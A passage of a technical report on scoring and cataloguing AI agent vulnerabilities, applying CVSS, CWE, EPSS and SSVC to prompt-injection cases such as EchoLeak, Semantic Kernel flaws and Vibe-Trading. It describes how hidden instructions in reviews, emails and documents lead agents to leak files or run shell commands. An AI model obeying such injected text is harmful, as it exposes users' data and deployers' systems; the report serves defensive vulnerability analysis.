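| User interaction required | 2.835 | 5.873 | 8.708 | 8.8 |
| High attack complexity | 2.221 | 5.873 | 8.094 | 8.1 |
| Both | 1.620 | 5.873 | 7.493 | 7.5 |

On FIRST's scale, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "High" and scores of 9.0 or more are "Critical", so only the first row is critical. These boundaries are approximate. The group that maintains CVSS assigned real vulnerabilities to severity levels, then worked with Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until the scores roughly matched those levels. It accepted errors of up to 0.5, so a combination the group considered high could score from 6.6 to 9.3.

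### Text that arrives in a document

A hostile hotel review reaches the agent over the internet, but under FIRST's guidance the attack vector can still be "local". FIRST recommends "network" if the program that receives the data contains the flaw, as when a browser plugin mishandles a web page. It recommends "local" if that program passes the data to a separate, vulnerable program, as when a browser saves an office document and then starts the office software. It also recommends "local" for a flaw in how a program reads documents, even if the victim downloaded the document from a website.

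"Network" is the better attack vector for a server-based agent like the hotel agent, because the same application fetches the text and runs the search, and nobody has to carry a file to the machine. An analyst who treated the page reader and search store as separate programs could choose "local" instead, which would lower the score from 9.8 to 8.4, or to 7.8 if the attack also required user interaction. A coding assistant that reads a file its owner copied from a USB drive is closer to the office software.

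Leaks are easier to classify. FIRST recommends "network" whenever an attack needs a network connection to succeed, even if it starts locally, and gives the example of a program tricked into sending sensitive data to an outside server. The attack that emailed out the salary spreadsheet is therefore a "network" attack, wherever the hidden instruction was.

### A model that obeys only sometimes

FIRST defines attack complexity as low when an attacker "can expect repeatable success". It is high when success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control and the attacker can't succeed at will. An injection that works in 3 runs out of 20 seems to have high complexity. One could argue that its complexity is low, because posting ten reviews takes little effort and, if the runs are independent, gives an 80% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.85^10).

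The attack complexity score should depend on which component the record describes as vulnerable, because FIRST scores exploitability relative to that component. In CVE-2026-26030 it is the search filter, which runs a suitably crafted city name every time it receives one. The model's unreliability affects one route to the filter, and the attack that Microsoft described in March doesn't use a model, so low complexity is the right score. In the parking memo case, the only thing that went wrong was the assistant's response to a document. The model's inconsistency is part of that flaw, so high complexity is easier to defend.

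CVSS's Attack Complexity metric is crude because it has only two values, low and high. An attack that works in 1% of runs and one that works in 90% would both be rated high if the analyst considered neither repeatable. A published success rate, with the model's version, gives a deployer more information than a score of 9.8 or 8.1.

FIRST tells analysts to assume that the attacker already knows the target's weaknesses, including its default defences. So if wording that gets past a filter works reliably, the weeks a researcher spent finding it don't make the attack complex. Defences that one customer has added affect only that customer's environmental score, the score adjusted for a particular installation.

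### The user's question and the attacker's permissions

The hotel agent reads the hostile review only because somebody asks it for a room. Under the CVSS specification, the score for user interaction depends on whether the attacker can succeed alone or "a separate user (or user-initiated process) must participate in some manner". On a literal reading, an ordinary question counts as participation, so the analyst should score user interaction as "required". The user doesn't have to have been careless, since FIRST's example of required interaction is an administrator installing an application.

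Analysts don't always read it this way. Microsoft and NVD both scored user interaction as "none" for EchoLeak, although the employee had to ask Copilot something before it retrieved the malicious email. They may have reasoned that people who have Copilot will use it sooner or later, so an attacker only has to wait. But that is also true of many attacks that count as requiring interaction, such as a malicious web page on a popular site. "None" fits better for an agent that reads every incoming email automatically.

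The privileges rating depends on the access the attacker needs, not the access the user or agent has. The author of a web page needs no account on the travel company's server, so the rating is "none" even if the agent that reads the page has an administrator's powers. This is consistent with FIRST's guidance, under which attacks that trick a user, such as a malicious PDF, are usually rated "none". The warehouse worker who wrote the parking memo needed an account that let him share documents, so "low" fits his attack.

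The analyst considers the agent's powers when scoring impact, counting only what the attacker gains. A user who tricks an assistant on their own laptop into writing a file gains nothing, so the score is 0. If a stranger's web page makes the office assistant send out the salary spreadsheet, the attacker gains confidential data but no power to change it. That leak scores 6.5, or medium, with high confidentiality impact, user interaction required, no privileges required, low attack complexity and unchanged scope. The parking memo, with low privileges required and high attack complexity, scores 4.8.

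Two rules in FIRST's CVSS guide are easy to misapply to agents. An attack that deletes files while the service keeps running harms integrity, not availability, because availability in CVSS refers to the service itself. Analysts should also score only the harm the attacker can confidently cause. If a flaw reveals an API key, they should count the loss of confidentiality, but not what the attacker might do with the key unless the flaw also gives the attacker a way to use it.

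### The official vectors for Semantic Kernel

A vector is a short string of the analyst's abbreviated answers, such as `AV:N` for a network attack. MITRE's copy of the record for CVE-2026-26030 lists a network attack, low complexity, low privileges, no interaction, changed scope and high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. The official record for CVE-2026-25592, also held by MITRE, has the same vector, as does the advisory data in GCVE's *GHSA-2ww3-72rp-wpp4* (2026).

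With changed scope, the constant for low privileges is 0.68, so exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.68 × 0.85 = 3.110. Impact is 6.048. The score is 1.08 × (3.110 + 6.048) = 9.890, which rounds up to 9.9, but both official records list a score of 10. The simplest explanation is that software rounded 9.9 to a whole number. The formula would give 10 if the attacker needed no privileges, but the vectors specify low privileges.

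Microsoft (2026) gives the search-filter flaw a base score of 9.9 but describes the required privileges inconsistently. It states in one FAQ answer that any authenticated attacker could exploit the flaw, but in another it describes an attack "without needing to sign in". The second description fits an application that is open to the public, and under FIRST's worst-case approach, Microsoft should have scored the privileges required as "none".

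Microsoft's scope rating is also doubtful. Scope changes when a flaw lets an attacker affect resources under a different security authority, which is a mechanism that controls access, such as an operating system or sandbox. In FIRST's guide, scope changes when a program escapes from a virtual machine to its host. It doesn't change when a malicious PDF takes over a simple reader and then damages other files on the same computer, because the operating system governs both the reader and the files.

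The search filter resembles the PDF reader. Microsoft says the attacker's code runs with the application's permissions, but doesn't name the second security authority. Calling the restricted environment in which Semantic Kernel ran the filter a sandbox seems generous, because the check shared a process with everything it was meant to protect. The case for changed scope is much stronger for the download helper, because it carried a hostile script out of a Hyper-V session. Leaving the agent's process isn't enough by itself to change scope, since an ordinary application may also be allowed to start programs or write files.

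If an analyst corrected both doubtful answers for the search filter, to no privileges and unchanged scope, the score would only drop from 9.9 to 9.8 because the corrections almost cancel out. If the analyst corrected only the scope and left privileges at low, the score would be 8.8, which is no longer critical.

In the download helper's case, the script in the Startup folder runs only when someone signs in. Counting that sign-in as user interaction would lower the flaw's score from 9.9 to 9.0. The official score lists user interaction as "none", which is reasonable if the analyst is scoring the file write itself, since the write needs no sign-in.

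Microsoft also gives the search-filter flaw a temporal score, which reflects exploit code, fixes and confidence in the report at a given time. In March, it marked exploitation as unproven (0.91), an official fix as available (0.95) and the report as confirmed (1), so 9.9 × 0.91 × 0.95 rounds up to 8.6. If Microsoft had changed "unproven" to "proof-of-concept" (0.94) after its own researchers demonstrated the attack in May, the score would have risen to 8.9.

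Severity labels vary even more than scores. CVE-2026-26030 has a score of 9.9, which is "Critical" on FIRST's scale, but Microsoft rates it "Important" and considers exploitation unlikely. ManageEngine's page lists the same 9.9 as "Moderate". Suppliers can use their own labels, but a deployer comparing products needs the CVSS vector.

### Scoring a library by its worst reasonable use

Semantic Kernel runs as part of an application that a developer builds, so anyone scoring a flaw in the framework has to imagine that application. FIRST recommends scoring a library for "the reasonable worst-case implementation scenario" and stating the assumptions. For example, an analyst scoring a flaw in an image-conversion library should assume that a program accepts images from strangers over a network and passes them to the library unchecked. If the library might run with either normal or high privileges,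 the analyst should assume high privileges.

The analyst should likewise assume any configuration the attack needs, unless that configuration is unreasonable because it disables security features or contradicts the supplier's documentation. Using the In-Memory Vector Store in its default configuration to search a small set of hotels is clearly reasonable. Opening a shell tool to the public may be unreasonable if the supplier explicitly told developers never to do so. A clear warning therefore helps the supplier in scoring, as it does in the decision to assign a CVE identifier.

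Developers who use the framework are supposed to calculate the score again for their own products. These scores for CVE-2026-26030 are illustrations and assume unchanged scope:

| Application | What differs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A public hotel site passes visitors' filter strings to the search | Nothing; this is the worst case | 9.8 |
| The same site, open only to people with accounts | Low privileges | 8.8 |
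| A hostile review changes the city in another user's search, but the model complies only occasionally | High complexity and user interaction | 7.5 |
| A developer's private agent reads only the developer's own text | No attacker gains anything | 0 |
| The application never uses the In-Memory Vector Store | The faulty code never runs | 0 |

The guidance justifies a near-maximum score for the search filter. A public travel site is an ordinary use of a search library, and an attacker who reaches the filter can run programs. The supplier can't know how many applications have an approval step or a locked-down server, and a low score could mislead developers whose applications have neither. FIRST's rule on multiple scores also supports a high score. If a flaw has different scores on different platforms and the record gives only one, it must be the highest.

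But a reasonable worst case is narrower than the worst case anyone can imagine, and an analyst should be able to describe it. Neither official Semantic Kernel record describes the application behind its score. The download helper's record would be more useful if it specified that the score assumes a public agent using `SessionsPythonPlugin` on a Windows server, because a deployer could then see which parts don't apply. Without such a description, near-maximum scores for every framework mostly show that frameworks can be connected to powerful things, and don't help a company with ten such alerts decide which to deal with first.

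Environmental scores are meant to help with that choice. Suppose the travel company runs its agent in an account so restricted that an attacker could do only limited harm to each of the three properties. Changing the three impact ratings from high to low reduces the score from 9.8 to 7.3. The company has to do this rescoring itself, and the lower score is correct only if the account is as restricted as the company believes.

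### Chains that begin with an injection

Some people would score prompt injection and the faulty tool as a chain of two vulnerabilities. CVSS rates individual vulnerabilities, but FIRST's guide allows a combined score if one flaw makes another reachable. The analyst should list each flaw with its own score, then calculate the combined score from the exploitability of the flaw that is easier to exploit and the more serious impact.

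In FIRST's example, flaw A gives full control of a machine but needs a local account, and scores 7.8. Flaw B lets a remote attacker run code with limited effects if a user cooperates, and scores 6.3. An attacker can use B to get the local access that A needs. The chain combines B's exploitability with A's impact and scores 8.8.

For an agent, the chain's exploitability metrics come from the injection and its impact metrics from the tool. If the injection needs a user to ask a question and works only sometimes, the chain into the search filter scores 7.5. In FIRST's example, flaw A needs no user interaction, but the chain still requires it because flaw B does. An analyst therefore can't choose the less restrictive value for each metric separately, which would mean taking low complexity from the filter and ignoring the model's unreliability.

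This may not count as a chain, which needs at least two vulnerabilities. A supplier that doesn't accept prompt injection as a vulnerability has only the framework's flaw to score, with injection as one way to reach it. The supplier would score that flaw for its worst reasonable use, which gives 9.8. Treating injection as a separate vulnerability can therefore lower the published score, but only for an attack through the model. The filter's own record should keep the higher score, because an application can expose the filter without a model.

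The guidance works better for AutoJack. If a CNA assigned separate identifiers to the missing login check and the unrestricted command, the command might look less dangerous on its own because an attacker would have to log in first. A chained score would measure the severity of the two flaws together.

### Two scores for EchoLeak

Microsoft scored CVE-2025-32711 at 9.3, and NVD scored it at 7.5. GCVE (2025) reproduces both vectors, and each produces its published score. According to the change history in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Command Injection Vulnerability* (2025), NVD received Microsoft's vector on 11 June 2025, when the flaw became public, and added its own on 10 July.

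They agree on six of the eight answers: network attack, low complexity, no privileges, no user interaction, high confidentiality impact and no availability impact. They disagree on scope and integrity.

| Scope | Integrity impact | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | None | 7.5 (NVD) |
| Unchanged | Low | 8.2 |
| Changed | None | 8.6 |
| Changed | Low | 9.3 (Microsoft) |

Scope affects the score slightly more than integrity does. NVD could argue that Copilot read emails and files with the employee's own permissions, so the attacker never reached a second security authority. This resembles FIRST's example of SQL injection, which usually leaves scope unchanged if the website and its database share credentials. Microsoft could argue that the hostile answer made the employee's application load an image and send out data. FIRST likewise counts a web application flaw that affects a visitor's browser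 as a scope change. Both arguments are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on where the boundary lies between Copilot and the application displaying its answer.

The attacker altered Copilot's answer by getting an image into it. That seems enough for a low integrity impact, although the altered answer mattered mainly as a way to get the data out. Microsoft's answers deserve more weight on the facts because it knew how its service worked, while NVD had a one-sentence public description. Microsoft also gave the higher score, even though a supplier has an obvious interest in lower scores for its own products.

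Neither of them counted the employee's question as interaction. If both had, Microsoft's score would have fallen to 8.2 and NVD's to 6.5.

Two later Copilot records show why a score needs its vector. Both were issued on 7 August 2025 with the same short description, "Microsoft 365 Copilot BizChat Information Disclosure Vulnerability". INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a score of 6.5 in *CVE-2025-53774* (2025) and 8.2 in *CVE-2025-53787* (2025). A reader who sees only the description and the score can't tell what made the second flaw worse. As the EchoLeak variations show, 8.2 could mean changed scope with user interaction, or unchanged scope without it. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the vector too.

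### What CVSS 4.0 changes

Version 4.0, which FIRST published in 2023, addresses several of the doubts about agents, although it doesn't mention a model's success rate as a metric either. *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*, FIRST's summary of the changes, says the new version adds a metric for attack requirements, divides user interaction into passive and active, and scores impacts on the vulnerable system separately from impacts on subsequent systems. Version 4.0 also removes the Scope metric.

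Attack requirements are conditions that must be present in the target. Tenable's *CVSSv4 is coming* gives the example of a file transfer program exploitable only if its owner has enabled a particular protocol. Debricked's *The CVSS score gets updated to CVSS v4.0* includes conditions that force an attacker to launch an attack several times, and distinguishes them from measures meant to stop attacks. By that distinction, a model's random variation is an attack requirement, while a classifier that looks for injected instructions affects attack complexity. A model's training to resist injection is harder to place because it is a defence whose success varies randomly. An analyst could reasonably use either metric but shouldn't use both for the same failures.

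Debricked explains that the new kinds of user interaction are passive, which the user couldn't reasonably recognise as part of an attack, and active, which an educated user could. Asking the hotel assistant for a room is passive, while approving a tool call that copies the server's passwords is active, at least if the approval screen shows the command. The harmless-looking link in GitLab Duo Chat falls somewhere between, because the user had to click but had little reason to be suspicious.

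With the new impact metrics, Microsoft and NVD would each score EchoLeak's impact on Copilot separately from its impact on other systems, instead of choosing one value for scope. They might still disagree about where Copilot ends, but readers could see that this was what they disagreed about. For Semantic Kernel's download helper, the analyst would have to state whether the agent's host was the vulnerable system or a subsequent one. The two Semantic Kernel flaws might then have different vectors, as their different boundaries suggest they should.

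Version 4.0 also changes how analysts calculate scores. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that the scores rely on experts' comparisons of groups of vectors, so the calculations for version 3.1 don't carry over. New names show which metrics a score includes. For example, CVSS-B is a base score alone, and CVSS-BTE also accounts for threats and the user's environment. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* again describes the supplier's base score, which customers are expected to refine, as a reasonable worst case, this time "in an unmitigated environment". A framework's score will therefore still be high under version 4.0.

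### Clicks and signs of exploitation

Other measures leave out some of the factors that CVSS handles badly for agents. Microsoft has a separate severity table for AI flaws, which considers the impact and how many clicks the victim must make. Counting clicks is easier than judging user interaction, as CVSS requires. EchoLeak needed no clicks and joaxcar's attack on GitLab needed one, so the table would treat them differently, even though both victims also had to ask a question. For the search filter, an attacker who submits a filter string directly can run code without a click from anyone, which is the worst case for both impact and clicks. The table is a practical way for one company to sort reports, but it doesn't help with an injection that rarely works, and counting clicks doesn't show whether the user understood what they were approving.

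The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates daily the probability that somebody will observe exploitation activity in the next 30 days. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) sorts flaws by answers to a few questions instead of calculating a number. In its SSVC entries in CVE records, CISA answers three of them: whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and how much technical control it would give.

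| Flaw | CVSS 3.1 | EPSS | SSVC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-26030, search filter | 9.9 | 0.089 | No exploitation; not automatable; total impact |
| CVE-2026-25592, download helper | 9.9 | 0.0007 (0.07%) | No exploitation; not automatable; total impact |
| CVE-2025-32711, EchoLeak | 9.3 or 7.5 | 0.0717 (7.17%) | No exploitation; automatable; total impact |

Exploit Intel's page on CVE-2026-25592 lists the download helper in the 21st EPSS percentile, below most other flaws, despite its near-maximum CVSS score. ManageEngine gives a figure of 0.089 for the search filter but doesn't specify whether it is a fraction or a percentage, so it could mean 8.9% or 0.089%. Deployers should look up the current estimates rather than rely on these figures.

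EchoLeak's EPSS score, dated 16 November 2026 in GCVE's copy, was about a hundred times the download helper's and higher than the scores of 94% of flaws. Such a high score is odd because Microsoft's customers had nothing left to patch. Publicity or public demonstrations may have raised it. EPSS also forecasts exploitation that somebody observes, and an injected instruction in an email may be much harder to recognise than a familiar attack on a web server. A low EPSS score for an agent flaw is therefore weak evidence that nobody is exploiting it.

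SSVC's advantage is that a deployer can see and question each answer. CISA considered EchoLeak automatable but not the Semantic Kernel flaws. That is plausible, since an attacker can send the same email to thousands of employees, while each Semantic Kernel application has its own tools and prompts. CISA made both Semantic Kernel assessments in February 2026, three months before Microsoft's researchers published their demonstration, so the answer on exploitation needs checking. The answers also involve judgment. Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that CISA first recorded EchoLeak's technical impact as "partial", but the current record lists an assessment of "total" dated three days later. "Partial" seems closer for a flaw that leaked data but didn't let the attacker control Microsoft's servers.

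### Scores for autonomy

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) adds properties of the agent, such as its autonomy, to a CVSS score. An injected instruction is more dangerous in an agent that can send email, remember instructions and act overnight than in one that asks its owner before every step, and CVSS has no metric for these differences.

The main objection to counting autonomy in a flaw's severity is that autonomy is a property of the deployment. Suppose two travel companies use the same vulnerable version of Semantic Kernel. One approves every search by hand and the other lets its agent run unattended. Both have the same faulty code and need the same update, but the flaw would have two severities, and the framework's supplier can't know either of them.

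The autonomy factor in AIVSS doesn't help much in scoring frameworks. If the analyst assumes a reasonable worst case, almost every framework is highly autonomous, because a developer can almost always connect powerful tools and turn approval off, so the factor can't show which flaw is worse. A supporter of AIVSS could fairly reply that some autonomy comes with the product. Semantic Kernel invokes functions automatically by default, and a framework that required approval by default would expose fewer deployers to the same mistake. But a worst-case score assumes that approval is off, whatever the default.

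CVSS allows such additions. FIRST's rules for extensions prohibit changing the existing metrics or formulas. New metrics must be in their own group, with a separate vector, and any new score must run from 0 to 10 and adjust an existing CVSS score. FIRST advises on extensions but doesn't officially approve them. An autonomy score published this way would show readers the original 9.9, the adjustment and the reason for it. With a single blended number, they couldn't tell whether a high score came from the flaw in the code or from the agent's autonomy.

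The weights would also need evidence. CVSS 3.1's results were at least compared with experts' ratings of real vulnerabilities. To test autonomy weights in a similar way, researchers could ask experts to rank known agent flaws under several deployments, or check whether the agents with the highest scores later suffered the most harm. The second test would be difficult for now because so few incidents have been recorded.

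The travel company can still use the questions. It knows which tools its hotel assistant has, whether anyone approves the calls, and whose reviews the model reads. If it learns of a flaw in `save_itinerary`, those facts should affect how quickly it responds, and it can disconnect the tool the same day. The CVE record can't contain that information for every company that runs the code.

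## What the published records say and leave out

A CVE record could describe the agent on which a researcher demonstrated the flaw, even though it could not describe every company's agent. Records for agent flaws rarely include this description, partly because the format has no fields for the details that matter most.

### What goes into a record

The CVE Program's rules require some contents, recommend others and leave the rest to the CNA.

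| Level | Contents |
|---|---|
| Required | A product that is or may be affected; the type or cause of the flaw; a description in English; a public source other than the record itself; any tags that apply |
| Recommended | A CWE label for the type or cause; the fixed version; the component, function or command, if readers need it to tell the flaw from similar ones |
| Optional | Other elements that the format supports, such as severity scores and credits |

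Version 4.2.0 lets a CNA publish a record without a type or cause if it can't determine one yet, as long as it adds one later. This could help when a researcher has shown that an agent leaks files but nobody knows whether the framework or a tool is at fault.

A reader judging an agent flaw would also want to know the model and its version, the system prompt, the enabled tools, the approval settings and the success rate, but CVE records have no dedicated fields for these. A CNA can put them in the description, although according to the rules the description is less important than it used to be because automated tools now handle more of the record. For agent flaws, the description may be the only part of the record that mentions a missing approval step, and a program can't reliably sort records by free text.

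The CVE record format has an underused "scenarios" entry for each severity score, where a framework supplier could describe the application it had in mind when it chose a worst-case score. In its record for CVE-2026-115415, a flaw in Strands Agents Tools, Amazon filled in this entry as "GENERAL" for each score.

### Two records compared

A catalogue page for CWE-1427, the Common Weakness Enumeration's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, reproduces several records in full, including Amazon's. Their descriptions vary in how specific they are. The record for DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source AI agent, identifies a faulty function, while the one for REMS, a monitoring product with a chat assistant, mentions only prompt injection.

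| Field | DeepSeek-Reasonix (CVE-2026-123653) | REMS (CVE-2026-126767) |
|---|---|---|
| CNA | VulDB | VulnCheck |
| Affected versions | 2.0 to 2.52.0 | Up to 1.0.0 |
| Fixed version | 2.53.0, with a link to the code change | None |
| Fault in the description | The function `discoverDocs` in `internal/memory/doc.go` | Prompt injection through the chat assistant |
| Harm in the description | None | A logged-in user can read the hidden system prompt |
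| CWE labels | CWE-1427 and CWE-349 (accepting untrusted data along with trusted data) | CWE-1427 |
| CVSS 3.1 score | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| Model, enabled tools, approval settings, success rate | Not given | Not given |

The DeepSeek-Reasonix record is more useful to a programmer because it leads to a specific function and its fix. But the description doesn't explain what an attacker gains. The file name of a linked write-up refers to command execution through `AGENTS.md`, an instruction file that coding agents read. If that is accurate, VulDB's rating of low impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability looks too mild.

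The REMS record describes the harm but lists no update to install. It links to a researcher's write-up, the product's home page and VulnCheck's own advisory, but not to an advisory from the supplier. VulnCheck rated the leak of the system prompt as a low loss of confidentiality and noted that the instructions could help someone craft further attacks, though the supplier could argue that a system prompt isn't a secret. The record omits the model's name and the attack's success rate, so a reader can't tell whether a later model update has already stopped the attack.

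A label for a code fault can leave out the model's role just as completely. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) describes an advisory for the library spacy-llm with the label CWE-94 (code injection). The label is correct, because an attacker could run code through a template. But the attack works through prompt templates and text written by a model, and neither the label nor the advisory's other structured fields record this.

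### Where each label puts the fault

A CNA's choice of CWE label implies where the mistake was. CWE-94 (code injection) and CWE-22 (path traversal) place it at the sink, as in Semantic Kernel's search filter, where the framework ran a city name as code. CWE-1426 (improper validation of generative AI output) places it one step earlier, where the product accepted the model's output without checking it. CWE-1427 places it before the model ran, in how the product built the prompt.

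The Common Weakness Enumeration classes CWE-1427 as a kind of command injection (CWE-77). The word "neutralization" in its title suggests that a developer could make hostile text harmless, which David C doubts is fully possible in a prompt. According to the entry, a model often can't tell malicious instructions from legitimate ones, yet it recommends validating input and blocking markup that has a special meaning for the model. It says the weakness can arise at several stages, including design, training, configuration and integration, so the label doesn't identify which party made the mistake.

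The entry's mapping advice tells analysts to confirm that the weakness involves improper neutralisation while the product generates a prompt. They may need a different label if the main concern is:

- sensitive information that the product accidentally put in the prompt
- prompts built from third-party sources that the product should not have trusted, as can happen with indirect injection
- jailbreaking

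By that advice, CWE-1427 may be the wrong label for the hostile hotel review, since the root cause could be the decision to trust strangers' reviews. But the entry's description also mentions untrusted external sources, such as Wikipedia pages that an application retrieves, so a CNA can find support for using the label or rejecting it.

In practice, CNAs use the label for indirect injection. GitLab used it for CVE-2024-3303, in which the attacker's text was in a comment, and VulnCheck has used it for two records with "Indirect Prompt Injection" in their titles. VulDB's extra label for DeepSeek-Reasonix, CWE-349, is closer to the mapping advice because it describes mixing trusted and untrusted data.

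The page listed 29 records with the label in mid-November 2026. Of the six most recent, VulnCheck assigned four, and only Amazon's came from the product's own supplier. The number of records with this label therefore depends partly on the habits of a few CNAs. In Amazon's case, a crafted prompt could turn off a tool's protection for secrets and reveal cloud credentials. Another analyst might have blamed the tool for letting a prompt turn off its protection.

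Automated labelling is unlikely to settle such choices soon. At the CVE Program's July forum, Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University presented research on how well language models assign CWE labels. The models were better at detecting vulnerable code than at choosing the exact label, and they could identify the right family of weaknesses but pick the wrong weakness within it.

### One shell command under three labels

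CVE-2026-114107 concerns Vibe-Trading, an AI agent package. An attacker could hide instructions in a document or web page and make the agent run shell commands as root, the account with full control of the machine. VulnCheck chose only CWE-1427, although its description also mentions tools that pass the model's commands to a shell with no list of permitted commands and no approval step. An analyst could defend any of three labels:

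| Label | Where the fault is | Repair it suggests | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-78 (operating system command injection) | The tool passes whatever text it receives to a shell | Run only permitted programs, with their arguments kept separate | The model misuses a permitted program |
| CWE-1426 | The agent doesn't check the model's command before running it | Check each command against a policy or ask the user | The policy misses a harmful command, or the user approves it |
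| CWE-1427 | Outside text reaches the model mixed with its instructions | Mark or filter documents and web pages | The model obeys a hidden instruction anyway, and the shell runs the command |

The first two repairs could stop the attack even if the model followed the hidden instruction. The third works only if the model doesn't follow it, so VulnCheck's label suggests the weakest repair. CWE-78 is an awkward fit for a tool meant to run commands, as the Agno case showed. CWE-1426 fits better because it describes the missing check between the model and the shell. VulnCheck could have listed more than one, since the rules let a record give several types or causes.

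The three labels don't cover the decision to run commands as root or the flaw in `read_url`, another Vibe-Trading tool, which fetches any web address and lets an attacker send requests from the agent's server. A programmer could restrict `read_url` without changing the shell tools, which is a reason under rule 4.2.11 to give that flaw its own identifier. VulnCheck lists version 0.1.7 as fixed but doesn't describe the repair, so the record doesn't show which of these problems the developers addressed.

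### Code labels in GitHub's advisories

Shifat and colleagues looked for such patterns in 295 GitHub advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026. They searched for terms such as "langchain", "openai" and "mcp", then sorted the 133 affected packages by hand. Of these, 84 existed mainly to run or coordinate language models, and they accounted for 226 of the advisories. The most common label across the full set was code injection, with 24 uses, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialization, with 22 each. CWE-1427 wasn't among the ten most common.

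Two of the researchers then read 100 randomly chosen advisories and classified them using OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications. They found prompt injection in 18 and excessive agency, meaning a model had too much power or autonomy, in 20. Ten advisories involved both. Five of the 18 prompt-injection advisories were labeled CWE-77, and four were labeled as cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in a visitor's browser. A search for only CWE-1427 would miss any of these advisories without that label.

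Shifat and colleagues conclude that language models haven't produced new kinds of coding weakness, which supports Microsoft's view of its Semantic Kernel flaws. But the evidence is partly circular, because the study classified weaknesses by the labels in the advisories, and maintainers who think in terms of code will choose labels for code. The study provides stronger evidence for its other main finding, that GitHub's advisories have no structured field showing whether a model was involved. Without that field, the researchers had to sort the packages by hand.

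### From thirteen AI vulnerabilities to six thousand

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used language models to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. His system follows an actor-critic pattern, in which one component proposes an answer and another criticises it. It put each record in one of three categories:

- Non-AI
- AI supply chain, for traditional flaws in AI software (about 1.05% of records, or roughly 1,340)
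- Adversarial AI, for attacks on AI itself (about 0.52%, or roughly 670)

The system then matched the adversarial records to a NIST taxonomy of attacks, and some types of attack were poorly represented. Maugeri thinks that CVE records need more detail and that researchers should also read the full advisories and related CWE entries in future studies.

The study's abstract gives no error rate for the classifier, and the categories are so small that even a low rate could distort them. If the classifier wrongly put 0.5% of ordinary records in the adversarial category, it would add about 630 false cases, nearly as many as the whole category contains. The percentages are therefore best read as a rough guide.

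Other counts differ much more. Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* found four AI-related CVEs in 2024, all involving prompt injection, and thirteen in 2025 up to the time of writing. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story headlines are scarier than reality* covers more than 1,250. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* (Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues) counted 6,086 between 2018 and 2025.

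| Source | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency Security | Flaws in AI frameworks and their implementations, excluding secondary tools | 4 in 2024; 13 in part of 2025 |
| Shifat and colleagues | GitHub advisories for packages built around language models | 226 in about a year |
| Expel | CVEs from 50 AI vendors | Over 1,250 |
| Maugeri | Traditional flaws in AI software and attacks on AI | About 2,000 in 2021–2025 |
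| Girnus and colleagues | Flaws in AI systems, including graphics processors and their drivers | 6,086 in 2018–2025 |

More than half of the 6,086 CVEs in the largest total concern graphics processors and other AI hardware, mainly because of memory errors in low-level code. A flaw in a graphics driver can affect a computer that has never run a language model. The Trend Micro figures for 2021 to 2025 add up to 5,513, or about 3.3% of all CVEs, roughly twice the share Maugeri found.

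Fluency Security's count looks too low even for its stated purpose. It covers only part of 2025, and some GitHub advisories have no CVE identifier, but those differences are unlikely to explain the gap between 13 and 226.

Trend Micro's "agentic AI" category, its most relevant for agent frameworks, has 363 CVEs and grew from 74 in 2024 to 263 in 2025. Published records grew rapidly, but attacks may not have. Trend Micro's data on causes and severity is also limited, since only 664 of the 6,086 CVEs had CWE labels in its database and 2,829 had no severity score.

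### Fewer second opinions from the NVD

On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyse every record in the NVD. NIST (2026) attributes this to a 263% rise in CVE submissions between 2020 and 2025. NIST added details to nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still couldn't keep up.

NIST still lists every CVE but now gives priority to certain groups, including flaws in critical software and, as before, those in the catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. It marks the rest as lowest priority and doesn't schedule them for immediate analysis. Flaws in a small agent library with no known attacks could easily fall into this last group. *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (Underhill, 2026) describes the change as shifting more of the work of setting priorities to organisations.

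NIST also no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the CNA has provided one. Readers of a record like EchoLeak's, which Microsoft and the NVD scored differently, might now see only the supplier's score. Without NVD analysis, they may also see only the CNA's CWE label, as with Vibe-Trading.

NIST moved backlogged records published in the NVD before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. The two Semantic Kernel records date from February, so either would have been moved too if it was still waiting for analysis. Anyone can email NIST to request analysis or a separate score, and a deployer who depends on a neglected library has good reason to. NIST fulfils these requests only as resources allow.

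### What a scanner can find

The travel company can often learn from a scanner match which version to install, but some flaws have no repaired version. In Shifat and colleagues' set, 30 of the 162 advisories for Python packages had no fix when the researchers collected their data.

A scanner can even match a CVE record to the wrong software. CVE-2026-123498 concerns veans, a component of the task manager Vikunja that passes project and task text to a coding agent. The record includes a package address for veans, but its other machine-readable product name covers all of Vikunja. A scanner that uses the broader name could alert a company that has never connected a coding agent to its task list.

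A scanner can also miss a vulnerable version. The original submission about DeepSeek-Reasonix names version 1.17.8 in its title, while VulDB's list of affected versions starts at 2.0. The description covers versions "up to 2.52.0", which would include that version, but a scanner that reads only the list would not flag 1.17.8.

Aubrey Olandt recommended package URLs, which identify a package by its source and name, as a practical improvement. A company would include them in its software bill of materials, a list of its software's components, and use them to search for vulnerabilities. The Vibe-Trading record has a package URL, but the REMS record has neither a package URL nor a standard product name. Package URLs would reduce mistakes about which package a company has, but they wouldn't show what its agent can do.

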